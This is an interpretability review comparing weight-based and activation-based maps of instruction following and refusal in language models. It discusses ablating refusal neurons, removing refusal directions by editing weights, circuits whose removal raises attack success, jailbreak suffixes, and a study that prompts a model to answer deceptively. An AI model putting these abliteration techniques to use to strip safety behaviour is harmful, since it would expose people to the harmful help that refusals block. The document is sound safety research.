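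These late neurons pass the same two tests as the shallow ones, so they also count as sources if a source is a component whose trained weights are enough to restore much of the behavior. The names "source" and "execution" partly reflect which side of the anchor layer a neuron is on, and choosing another anchor layer would move some neurons from one group to the other. There is separate evidence that the groups do different jobs. The late neurons' weights correspond to recognizable words for the task, such as words about capitalization, and their effects are closer to additive. This evidence supports giving the late neurons a different name, but it doesn't suggest that training put the behavior only in the shallow layers.

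The contrast between heads and neurons before the anchor is harder to dismiss because both methods used the same anchor, but a component's position still affects the two methods differently. An activation just before the anchor contains the accumulated effects of all earlier changes, so activation patching will tend to favor that region. Weight patching may favor shallow neurons, because a changed weight in an early layer can act through every layer between it and the anchor, much as early noise did in the picture-naming study.

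For the capital-letters task in the 8B model, Sun and colleagues replaced the anchor score with the measure based on next-token probabilities and found nearly the same heads and neurons, so the choice of score didn't create the pattern in that case. However, an early weight has more layers to act through under either measure. Repeating the map with a random direction in place of v would show how strongly the method favors shallow neurons regardless of the behavior.

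The heads may also do more than pass the signal along. In the tuned models, the critical heads attended more to the instruction than in the base models. Sun and colleagues selected these heads by weight patching, so training must have changed their own weights in ways that affect the anchor score. The removal test doesn't settle whether the behavior needs those changes, because Sun and colleagues do not explain what replaced a removed head. If they deleted its output, the loss of accuracy shows only that the signal passes through the head, but if they restored the base model's weights, the same loss would show that the behavior needs what training changed there.

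Copying weights can also locate learned behavior in deep layers. Nief and colleagues trained four language models on made-up facts about film casts, then copied the trained weights into the original models at selected token positions. Copying them at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer restored almost all recall, while copying them at all other positions restored almost none. In the Gemma and Llama models, most of the recall at the last token came from the MLPs and attention output weights in the last quarter of the layers. Nief and colleagues contrast this with an earlier ablation study of factual recall, in which removing attention did more harm than removing MLPs. As with instruction following, the result depended on whether the experimenters removed components or copied their weights.

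Nief and colleagues found these late weights by copying them into a model already trained on sentences of the same form, but without the particular facts. That model could supply the input the late weights needed, which the original model might not have been able to do. Sun and colleagues start from the base model and copy one component at a time, so their method would tend to miss late weights of this kind. The preference for shallow neurons may therefore arise partly because early changes are more likely to work on their own.

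## Refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B and three gradient methods

Perturbation probing changes the prompt rather than the model's weights. Liu and colleagues misspell the dangerous words in a harmful request, such as "metahmphetamine" for "methamphetamine", and record how each MLP neuron responds. The misspelling changes the tokens the model receives but leaves the request readable to a person. The method is still useful for comparison with weight-based maps because its score also uses each neuron's output weights and Liu and colleagues tested it against three gradient scores.

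### How the score works

A token's logit is the dot product of the final residual stream, h, with a fixed vector for that token. Averaging these vectors over the refusal openers and subtracting the average over the compliant openers gives a direction d. The refusal logit gap is then F = d·h plus a constant. Neuron n writes its activation aₙ times a fixed vector wₙ into the stream, so it pushes the gap directly by (d·wₙ)·aₙ. Its score is

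Iₙ = (d·wₙ) · [aₙ(misspelled) − aₙ(original)]

The first factor is computed from the weights alone, and the second from two forward passes. Liu and colleagues take the root mean square of each neuron's scores over 16 harmful prompts and rank the neurons by the result.

The factor d·wₙ covers only the direct route from the neuron to the output, whereas attribution patching would use the gradient of F instead and cover every route. The score should therefore favor neurons near the end of the network. Consistent with this, all 50 top neurons were in layers 29–35 for seven of the eight behaviors tested in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0. For six of the eight, including arithmetic and factual recall, ablating the top neurons had no effect. We can therefore learn little about refusal in particular from a late location.

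### Fifty neurons near the output

For refusal, the top 50 neurons make up 0.014% of the model's 350,208. Liu and colleagues place them in layers 29–35, although their list of the top 20 includes two from layer 28. They tested the set in several ways:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablate the 50 neurons | Gap falls by 64% |
| Ablate 50 random neurons from the same layers | Gap rises by 0.2% |
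| Ablate 50 random neurons from early layers | Gap falls by 0.7% |
| Copy the 50 activations from a harmful prompt into a harmless one | Explains 89.5% of the gap; 6 of 6 harmless requests refused |
| Restore the 50 original activations on misspelled prompts | Recovers 107.7% of the lost gap |

The first result comes from the same 16 prompts used to select the neurons. On 200 new prompts from HarmBench, the gap fell by 56.6% (95% confidence interval: 52.8% to 60.4%). Ranking the neurons separately on each half of the prompts produced two lists of 50 that had 47 neurons in common.

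Random neurons are a weak control here because most neurons contribute little to the gap, whereas ablating neurons that strongly increase it is almost guaranteed to lower it. Summing the direct contributions of the 50 neurons predicted a fall of 38.5 in d·h, and the measured fall was 37.9. This confirms that direct contributions account for nearly all of these neurons' effect in Qwen3-4B, but it doesn't show that misspelling the prompt helped to find them. A stricter control would ablate neurons that contribute equally to the gap but respond little to the misspelling.

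### Comparison with gradients

The simplest of the three gradient methods ranks neurons by ∂F/∂aₙ. Gradient × activation multiplies this by aₙ, which estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero. Integrated gradients, which Eswar and colleagues used to rank rows of weights, averages the gradient over 20 steps. Liu and colleagues ablated the top 10 or 50 neurons from each ranking and measured the change in the gap. This table gives the result of whichever gradient method lowered it most:

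| Model | 10 neurons: best gradient method | 10 neurons: prompt-based score | 50 neurons: best gradient method | 50 neurons: prompt-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | −2.1% | +4.5% | −31.6% | −29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | −40.7% | −56.2% | −51.7% | −61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −31.5% | −26.4% | −63.0% | −56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −48.5% | −50.7% | −64.1% | −58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −18.7% | +3.6% | −49.4% | −33.7% |
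| Llama-3.1-8B | −25.2% | −10.7% | −43.4% | −30.2% |

They conclude that their score does better on Qwen models and gradients do better on Llama models. Gradients do better in all four Llama comparisons, but their score does better in only three of the eight Qwen comparisons, two of them on Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most. Choosing the best of three gradient methods favors gradients, but integrated gradients alone also lowers the gap more than their score does in five of the eight Qwen comparisons.

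The largest advantage is also doubtful. Ablating ten neurons in Qwen3-4B lowered the gap by 56.2% in this comparison but by only 1.8% on the 200 HarmBench prompts, where ablating 20 lowered it by 39.7%. The paper doesn't explain the difference or test the gradient rankings on those prompts.

Liu and colleagues argue that gradients find neurons that matter for any task, while their score finds neurons specific to refusal. But these gradients are of the refusal gap, so they are specific to refusal in the same sense. Unlike the score, they don't compare the original and misspelled prompts. Liu and colleagues also credit their score with separating neurons that promote refusal from neurons that oppose it, but ranking by root mean square discards the sign. In Qwen3.5-2B, ablating the top ten neurons by plain gradient raised the gap by 31.6%, but ablating the top ten by their score also raised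 it, by 4.5%.

Another explanation in the paper is based on the ratio between the last MLP's contribution to the gap and the contribution already present in the residual stream. Across 13 models, a higher ratio went with a larger effect of ablation (R² = 0.81). The ratio doesn't predict which method wins, however. Gradients won on Llama-3.2-3B (ratio 0.62) and Qwen2.5-7B (1.06), but lost one comparison on Qwen2.5-14B (0.23). Liu and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that the model family matters more.

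The missing indirect routes are a more plausible reason for the Llama results. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating 50 neurons changed d·h by 11% more than the direct pushes predicted, and ablating 1,000 changed it by 37% more. Gradients include these routes, so they should have an advantage where the routes matter. Testing attribution patching would separate the benefit of comparing prompts from the harm of ignoring later layers, but Liu and colleagues did not include it.

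Ablating the selected neurons in Gemma-2-9B had no effect on the refusal gap, however many they removed. They attribute this to an extra normalization step, which rescales each block's output before it is added to the stream. That step also invalidates the score, since using d·wₙ is valid only if the output reaches the stream unchanged. They propose a correction that changes each activation slightly and measures F directly, but it is unclear whether they used it to select these neurons. Normalization can't be the whole explanation, because ablating 200 neurons selected for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claims, lowered the corresponding gap in the same model by 58%.

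### Refusal wording and willingness to help

Ablating these 50 neurons usually changed the form of the response, but the model complied with only 3 of 520 AdvBench requests. That seems to conflict with a smaller test in the same paper, in which 12 of 14 refusals flipped to compliance.

The two tests labeled responses differently, which probably explains most of the difference in their results. For the 520 requests, Liu and colleagues distinguished formulaic refusals, warnings that offer no help, unclear responses and harmful compliance. In 296 cases, a refusal such as "I'm unable to assist with that request" became a warning that the act is illegal and unethical. Another 96 refusals became unclear responses. The smaller test recorded only whether the model refused or complied, and the paper doesn't define compliance. If every response without a formulaic refusal counted as compliance, the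 larger test would have 395 flips out of 520, or 76%, not far from the smaller test's 12 out of 14, or 86%.

The gap supports the same conclusion. In the smaller test it fell by about half, so its average was still positive, which predicts refusal. That test also reused the 16 prompts used to select the neurons (the intact model refused 14 of them). It cut each response off after 60 tokens, so a response that began like compliance and then turned into a warning could have counted as a flip.

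The figure of 3 is also uncertain. Some of the unclear responses began to comply. One request to glorify suicide produced the opening of a short story, and a request for climate denial produced the start of an article titled "The Climate Change Myth". Conversely, the published example of harmful compliance answers a request for software to hack voting systems, but begins by explaining that such software is illegal. If the warnings are labeled correctly, the ablated model gave some harmful help on at most 99 of the 520 requests, or 19%.

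Liu and colleagues conclude that safety training added a thin template of refusal phrases over more robust warnings learned in pretraining. The warnings survived the ablation of 500 neurons. At 1,000 neurons, all 14 refusals flipped and the gap turned negative, but without the four labels it isn't clear whether the model still gave warnings. The base version of a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, already had a gap of about 4, compared with 16 after chat training. This fits their account, but it concerns the openers, not the warnings.

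Selecting neurons by the first token of a refusal may also miss neurons that matter a few tokens later. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating neurons selected for the first word of "I can't" produced compliance on none of 16 prompts, while ablating neurons selected for the final "'t" produced it on 14. The lists for different positions shared at most 5 of 50 neurons. Yet ablating the lists for the first four positions together produced compliance on only 1 prompt. In a Qwen model, the combined list produced compliance on 15 of 16 prompts and the list for the first word on 6. These counts rely on the same undefined compliance label.

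### Where circuit searches place refusal

Attribution patching has a similar limitation, since it usually scores a single next token. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo et al., 2025) notes that it works poorly on refusals that extend over many tokens. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) addresses this by scoring every position in a response separately. The paper studies steering, which pushes a model toward or away from refusal by adding a vector to its activations. In three models with 2 to 8 billion weights, about 10% of the connections between components recovered 85% of the steered behavior.

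Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, traced connections before and after layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that scores connections using gradients averaged between a normal run and an altered one. In the altered run, they deleted the refusal direction, a vector in activation space whose removal suppresses refusals. Keeping the normal values on 699 of the 260,956 earlier connections restored 98.8% of the residual stream's component along this direction at layer 15. After that layer, 8,000 of 194,117 connections carried most of the effect of steering against refusal. Steering cut refusals from 98.4% to 3.1% through all connections and to 9.4% through only these 8,000, but had no effect through a random set of the same size.

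These circuits contain few connections but span the network's depth, partly because the search required complete paths. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also caution that the model may not normally use the connections that transmit an artificial change. For sycophancy, for instance, a small circuit transmitted the steering well, but the steered direction accounted for only 30% of the change produced by instructing the model to be less sycophantic.

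The training method can change the map even when the base model stays the same. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of three models to refuse, using example answers, answers with written reasoning, or preferences between answers. They patched the residual stream layer by layer, then tested MLPs and attention heads in the five layers with the largest effects:

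| Model | Example answers | Answers with reasoning | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One head in layer 30, which opposes refusal | MLP of layer 31 | Spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Similar effects across components | MLPs, with uneven effects | Similar effects across components |
| Qwen3-8B | MLPs | MLPs | MLPs |

Effects peaked in late layers in all nine trained models, but this is weak evidence that late layers compute refusal, because a late patch includes the effects of all earlier layers. The contrast between heads and MLPs is more informative, although some rankings were unstable when Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts. If the Gemma-2-9B model that Liu and colleagues tested is as redundant as two of these versions, removing 50 neurons might change little because other neurons produce the same effect.

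*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searched for a circuit with gradient descent instead of attribution, learning which components to switch off so that a model would answer harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9%. Switching off only neurons (0.32% of them) raised it to 96.1%, while switching off only heads (8.89%) raised it to 60.2% and lowered exam scores more. This doesn't settle whether attention or the MLPs matter more, because the paper's general definition of a neuron includes outputs of the attention matrices. Learning which components to switch off is also a restricted form of fine-tuning for harmful answers, so it can find components whose removal makes the model comply even if refusal doesn't normally happen there.

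Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, also identified "safety neurons" and used activations from a safety-trained model to make an unaligned model safer. Nguyen and colleagues summarize the result as 5% of neurons having more than 90% of the causal effect on safety. That 5% is about 350 times the share found in Qwen3-4B. The difference could come from the models and methods, or from the target, since Chen and colleagues worked with open-ended answers and Liu and colleagues selected neurons by the opening token. Changing the wording of a refusal may take far fewer neurons than changing how safe the answers are.

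Chen and colleagues also found that the neurons for safety and for helpfulness overlapped heavily, which they suggest may explain why safety training can make a model less helpful. Their safety training used (IA)³, which learns multipliers for activations and leaves the original weights unchanged, and they acknowledge that the result may not hold for ordinary fine-tuning. As in the instruction-following experiments, the neurons whose activations underlie safe behavior are not necessarily the ones where training introduced it.

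### Whether a neuron is a sensible unit

All the neuron rankings would be hard to interpret if each neuron had several unrelated functions. Many researchers have assumed this is the case, because neurons respond to such varied inputs. A common alternative to studying neurons is to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that activations can be described about as sparsely with MLP neurons as with those features, and uses gradients to trace circuits through neurons directly.

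Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, goes further and argues that most neurons are understandable on their own. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) states the claim as "about 90% of neuron poles have one main job", where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Of the 50 refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B, 28 have output weights that push toward compliance when the activation is positive, so they can support refusal only when it is negative. Ablating a neuron removes both poles, so it may also disrupt an unrelated job.

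Evidence from neuron outputs supports part of Cammarata's case. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both a question about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel, two seemingly unrelated inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Neurons can therefore be good units for describing a behavior even when no small group of them is responsible for it.

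The number of neurons needed also grows with model size. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, measured how much predictions worsened when only the most active neurons on each token were kept. inneratom-ai extended the test to 23 models. For the same small loss of accuracy, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A count of 50 neurons in a 4-billion-weight model may therefore not hold for larger models.

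A neuron with one clear function may predate safety training. When Liu and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, every weight change above their threshold was in attention, and none of the 50 neurons their method selected had changed that much. They infer that training rerouted signals through existing neurons. A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), also reports that fine-tuning reuses what neurons learned in pretraining, though for planted behaviors such as backdoors.

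The threshold could miss many small changes in the MLPs, and the grafting experiments on RoBERTa showed that the size of a weight change poorly predicts its importance. In a different Qwen model, Zong and colleagues transferred many more refusals by copying MLP weights than by copying attention weights. Copying the trained weights of these 50 neurons into the base model, and separately copying the attention weights, would show whether training changed the neurons themselves to produce refusals or only changed the signal they receive.

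## Refusal directions: where probes succeed and where ablation matters

Researchers can also look for refusal as a direction in the residual stream, to which many neurons and heads contribute. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Removing it made the models answer many harmful requests that they normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

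### Computing a direction and removing it

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream x at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, then subtracted one average from the other:

r = (mean of x over harmful prompts) − (mean of x over harmless prompts)

This gives a candidate direction for every layer and token position. They tested the candidates on a further 32 prompts of each kind and kept the direction whose removal lowered refusal most, provided that adding it caused refusals and removing it barely changed predictions on harmless prompts. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might only block the opening word of a refusal. The chosen layer ranged from 26% of the way through Llama-2 70B to 78% of the way through Qwen 72B.

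The direction was removed by subtracting the component of x along r at every layer and token position. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this cut refusals from 95% to 1%, and the share of answers that a classifier rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. Some answers were still safe even though they weren't refusals. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an altered Llama-3 70B explained why the Earth is round. Scores on most capability tests hardly changed, though every model did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Adding r at one layer instead led to refusals of harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

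Removing r worked less well when the system prompt called for caution. The altered Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of HarmBench requests with its default system prompt, compared with 79.9% without it. Since the model could no longer represent r, something else must have produced some of its refusals. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that r may represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

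### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They trained each direction so that removing it produced compliance, adding it produced refusal, and removing it left harmless answers alone. They then trained sets of perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_N for which every mixture

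λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N·b_N, with all λ ≥ 0

has the same effects. Such a set of mixtures is called a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the dimension grew.

Five perpendicular directions may not be five separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a perpendicular one became weaker in later layers, as if the second depended on the first. They therefore trained further directions, chosen so that removing one left the strength of the others unchanged. Each of these had a weaker effect on its own, but removing four or more together from Gemma 2 2B worked better than removing the mean-difference direction. Removing several mean-difference directions from different layers did not give the same improvement. This is fairly good evidence for separate mechanisms, but gradient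 descent can find directions that the model seldom uses, and all the training targets came from answers produced with the original direction.

The effect of removing a refusal direction also depends on the kind of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left a refusal rate of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in the categories unrelated to safety. The unaltered model scores 0.5 on their balanced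 test set, so most refusals in those categories seem to have remained.

### Readable at layer 8, needed at layer 16

Removing a refusal direction at every layer at once can't show where the model depends on it. Foo and Lee removed it at one layer at a time in five audio language models, each joining a speech encoder to a text model already trained for safety. They had a synthetic voice read 588 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one about the same subject, such as how security teams contain malware. They computed a separate direction for each layer and held out four whole categories of harm for the main tests.

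Their probe was simply the strength of x along each layer's direction. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. In Qwen2.5-Omni, which has 28 layers, AUROC was at least 0.997 at every layer they tested. Removal gave a very different profile:

| Where they removed the direction | Change in the refusal gap |
|---|---|
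| Projector (passes speech to the text model) | −0.013 |
| Layer 8 | −0.103 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

The effect at layer 8 is about one seventieth of the effect at layer 16, even though the probe is almost perfect at both layers. The layer 16 effect is also specific to that direction. Putting back each prompt's original value along it restored 95% of the lost gap, while putting back a value along a random direction restored none.

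The probe may have succeeded partly because the harmless requests were built from templates and the harmful ones were not, so it could separate them by wording without detecting harm. When Foo and Lee recomputed the directions with naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect shrank to −1.79 at layer 16 and −0.03 at layer 8. It was still far larger at layer 16, by a factor of about sixty.

The model uses the audio, even though the effect at the projector was small. Setting the speech encoder's whole output to zero lowered the gap by 4.7. None of the directions tested at the projector accounts for the model's dependence on the encoder.

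In the other four models the largest effects also came from the middle or later layers of the text model:

| Model | Gap before | Layer and change | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | 16: −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | 18: −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2.97 | 20: −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | 20: −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA | 8.18 | 20: −6.03 | 0% |

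The starting gap minus the change is negative for the top three models and positive for Ultravox and DeSTA, which kept nearly all their refusals. This is only suggestive, because the two columns come from separate runs. Voxtral and Audio Flamingo 3 also refused too few harmful requests to pass Foo and Lee's entry test, and the Audio Flamingo 3 direction was tested on the same prompts used to find it.

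### One layer or several

Removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 of Qwen2.5-Omni together lowered the gap by 6.01, or 85% of the effect at layer 16 in the same run. One possible explanation is self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a direction removed at an earlier layer. They can't do this if the experimenter keeps removing what they write. Foo and Lee point out that the test doesn't isolate self-repair, since removing the direction at layer 15 alone has a large effect. Removing the directions at layers 8 to 13 together would be a better test.

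A small effect at layer 8 doesn't require any compensation. Suppose the stream at layer 8 has strength c along that layer's direction r₈. Ignoring a rescaling step, removal subtracts c·r₈, and because layers only add to the stream, the direct change along layer 16's direction is

−c·(r₈·r₁₆)

plus any change in what layers 9 to 16 write. If r₈ and r₁₆ point in quite different directions, or if the later layers write most of the component along r₁₆ themselves, the direct change is small. Self-repair would mean that those layers write more along r₁₆ than they do in the intact model.

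*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) raises another doubt about self-repair. Suppose a component contributes 1 and a later head always subtracts 40% of that contribution. The output is 0.6, so removing the component lowers it by 0.6 instead of 1. The head seems to have compensated for 0.4 of the loss, but it is still following the same 40% rule. In a well-studied circuit for completing sentences with the right name, the paper traced apparent repair to this kind of subtraction, which already happens in the intact model. Nobody has reported the same test for refusal.

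The effect of ablation also depended on the layer in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026). Removing a harm direction at one selected layer cut refusals from about 94% to about 60%, while removing it at layer 4 or layer 30 cut them by only 5 to 8 percentage points. Even removal at the best single layer left most refusals in place, unlike Arditi and colleagues' removal at every layer.

### When a probe reads something the behavior doesn't use

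A probe can also succeed at every layer because it detects something other than the behavior being studied. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, trained probes for moral content on 25 checkpoints of OLMo-3, from early pretraining to the finished chat model, and the probes reached 100% accuracy on all of them. Yet removing the refusal direction eliminated refusals and left the model's moral judgments almost unchanged. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between 42 pairs of matched requests, about three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the directions for moral content. In a similar test on Llama, however, refusal depended more broadly on moral content.

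Models can also represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment that found a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful but no longer refused. A harmfulness probe would have flagged those prompts even though the model answered them.

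Studies of truthfulness give the most detailed comparison. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features. They ranked the features once by alignment with a truth probe and once by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 of the top 200 features were on both lists, against about 2 expected by chance. They then removed sets of 16:

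| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The paper's title overstates the results in its table. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect behavior. The alignment and gradient rankings perform equally poorly because both ignore how active each feature is. Multiplying each feature's score by its activity fixes much of this, similar to how SNIP improves on the plain gradient by multiplying it by the weight. These results come from one layer of one model.

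*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that in Minerva-7B, removing the direction of a probe for falsehood restored the true answer on none of 25 prompts, while removing a direction tied to the false answer's own token restored it on 11. The comparison somewhat favors the token direction, because that direction acts directly on the wrong answer. The probe also worked best at layers well before those where the removals took place.

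If removing what a probe reads doesn't change a model's behavior, that doesn't prove the model can do without the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives an example with two numbers. If the activations are (y, y) and the probe reads the first number, removing that number leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. If the model uses the second number, its behavior doesn't change, even though it needs y. If it uses the first, its behavior collapses, even though y is still there. In small networks trained to track the state of a sequence, new probes trained after the removal recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked.

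Jiang's remedy is to keep removing probe directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, removing the probe directions lowered accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 3%. The same procedure at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni would show whether refusal depends on any information a linear probe can read at that layer. There is also no general rule about whether probe accuracy or ablation damage peaks first. In Jiang's pretrained models, probe accuracy peaked several blocks later than the damage from removing a single direction.

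### Stable lists of neurons

*NeST* uses probes to choose which neurons to train for safety. For each prompt, it records every MLP neuron's highest activation across all tokens, then fits a linear probe in each layer to separate harmful prompts from reasoning questions. It keeps the neurons whose probe weights are positive and more than three standard deviations above the layer's average.

The average overlap between random seeds given earlier, 76.8%, means that two lists of equal length share about 87% of their members. The 90.2% average between harmful datasets means that they share about 95%. Across the ten models, the overlap between seeds ranged from 63.3% to 90.5%.

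These figures show that the probe keeps finding the same neurons, but it would do so even if those neurons had no effect. Any reasonable probe would select a neuron that fires on every harmful request, even if the neuron's output weights were zero and removing it would change nothing. A shared flaw in the data can also make a list stable. Both datasets were compared with the same reasoning questions, so neurons that distinguish short requests from long problems would be on both lists.

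The probe's settings also stayed fixed, and they can matter a great deal. When Tiwari and colleagues varied the regularization (the penalty on large weights) of a different truth probe, its training accuracy stayed above 0.98, but the overlap between its top 30 features and the original ones fell as low as 7%.

Training the selected neurons cut the average attack success rate from 44.5% to 1.1%. This shows that changing those neurons can produce refusals, but not that they produced the original ones. *NeST* doesn't test removing the selected neurons or training random ones instead. Either test would give better evidence of the selected neurons' role than another measure of overlap.

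### From a direction to the weights

Removing a direction from the activations is equivalent to editing weights. Let r now have length one, and suppose the stream x has no component along it when a block adds W·t, where W is the block's output matrix and t is that matrix's input. Removing the component along r from the sum gives

x + W·t − r·rᵀ(x + W·t) = x + (W − r·rᵀW)·t

because rᵀx = 0. Replacing W with W − r·rᵀW therefore has the same effect as removing the direction after the block. For this to hold throughout the network, Arditi and colleagues edit every matrix that writes to the stream: the token embeddings and the output matrices of every attention and MLP block, along with any output biases. In a 32-layer model that is 65 matrices.

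So the refusal direction has no single location in weight space. Each edit is also small. In a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, a typical direction accounts for 1/4,096 of a matrix's squared norm, so removing it changes the matrix by about 1/64 of its norm, or 1.6%. Random noise that small barely affected refusal in the safety basin experiments, so the edit works because of its direction rather than its size.

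The matrices don't all contribute equally. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly along r. A jailbreak suffix drew these heads' attention away from the harmful instruction, and the heads wrote much less along r.

The layer where removing r matters doesn't necessarily have the weights that produce the signal, as with activation patching. Removing r from the residual stream at layer 16 deletes everything earlier layers have written along r, whereas editing only layer 16's output matrices deletes just that layer's contribution.

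An edit in one place can still stop refusals. Subtracting the full mean-difference vector at one layer, instead of removing each prompt's component along it, is equivalent to changing one bias vector in the preceding MLP. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this also cut refusals to 1%, though it did more harm to the model's predictions on ordinary text. Llama 3 has no bias there, so the edit adds parameters that didn't exist during training and therefore can't be where safety training stored refusal.

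Comparing the chat model's weights with the base model's would come closer to an answer. For each output matrix, the size of rᵀ(W_chat − W_base) measures how much training changed the matrix's output along r. This measure would miss changes that act earlier in the computation by altering when a head or neuron becomes active. Finding those requires copying weights between the two models.

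## A bracket-matching circuit: weight sensitivity compared with ablation throughout training

Studies of refusal usually measure sensitivity and ablation with different prompts and different measures of refusal, so a disagreement between the two maps has many possible causes. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, removed most of these differences by measuring both for the same components, on the same inputs and with the same measure of damage, at 154 points in one model's training. They chose bracket matching instead of refusal because a simple algorithm gives the right answer and the exact value of every intermediate step.

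### The circuit

Pythia-1B is a base model with 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. Its developers released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved throughout pretraining. Ji and colleagues gave the model nested strings of four bracket types and tested the positions where the next token closes a bracket. The correct token matches the most recent bracket that is still open. The finished model ranks this token first 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually also legal at those positions. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

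The circuit was found with probes and interventions on activations, without weight sensitivity. It has 26 components. The heads and MLP of layer 0 encode the current bracket, while the MLPs of layers 1 to 5 and three early heads track which brackets are open. Five later heads retrieve the type of the last open bracket, and four late MLPs shape the prediction. When the 24 directions that encode the open brackets were deleted from the early components' outputs, accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting 24 random directions instead left accuracy at 58% or higher.

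Probes alone would have been a poor guide to what the network learned, because a linear probe could read the nesting depth from layer 2 of the untrained network with an R² of 0.86 on strings with two bracket types.

### What noise in one component measures

Let u be a change to the weights of one component, with all other weights fixed. Ji and colleagues measure the damage, K(u), by the KL divergence between the original and altered next-token probabilities, averaged over the tested positions. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat. Since K is lowest at the trained weights, it has no first-order term. Now let u = r·z, where z contains independent standard Gaussian numbers and r is the noise level, in units of the typical weight in the same matrix. For small r, the average damage is

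average of K(r·z) ≈ r²A + r⁴B

Odd powers of r cancel because z and −z are equally likely. A is half the trace of the component's Fisher matrix F, which contains the second derivatives of K at the trained weights. The trace sums the diagonal entries, one per weight, so A measures total sensitivity without showing whether it comes from a few weights or millions. B contains the fourth-order effects.

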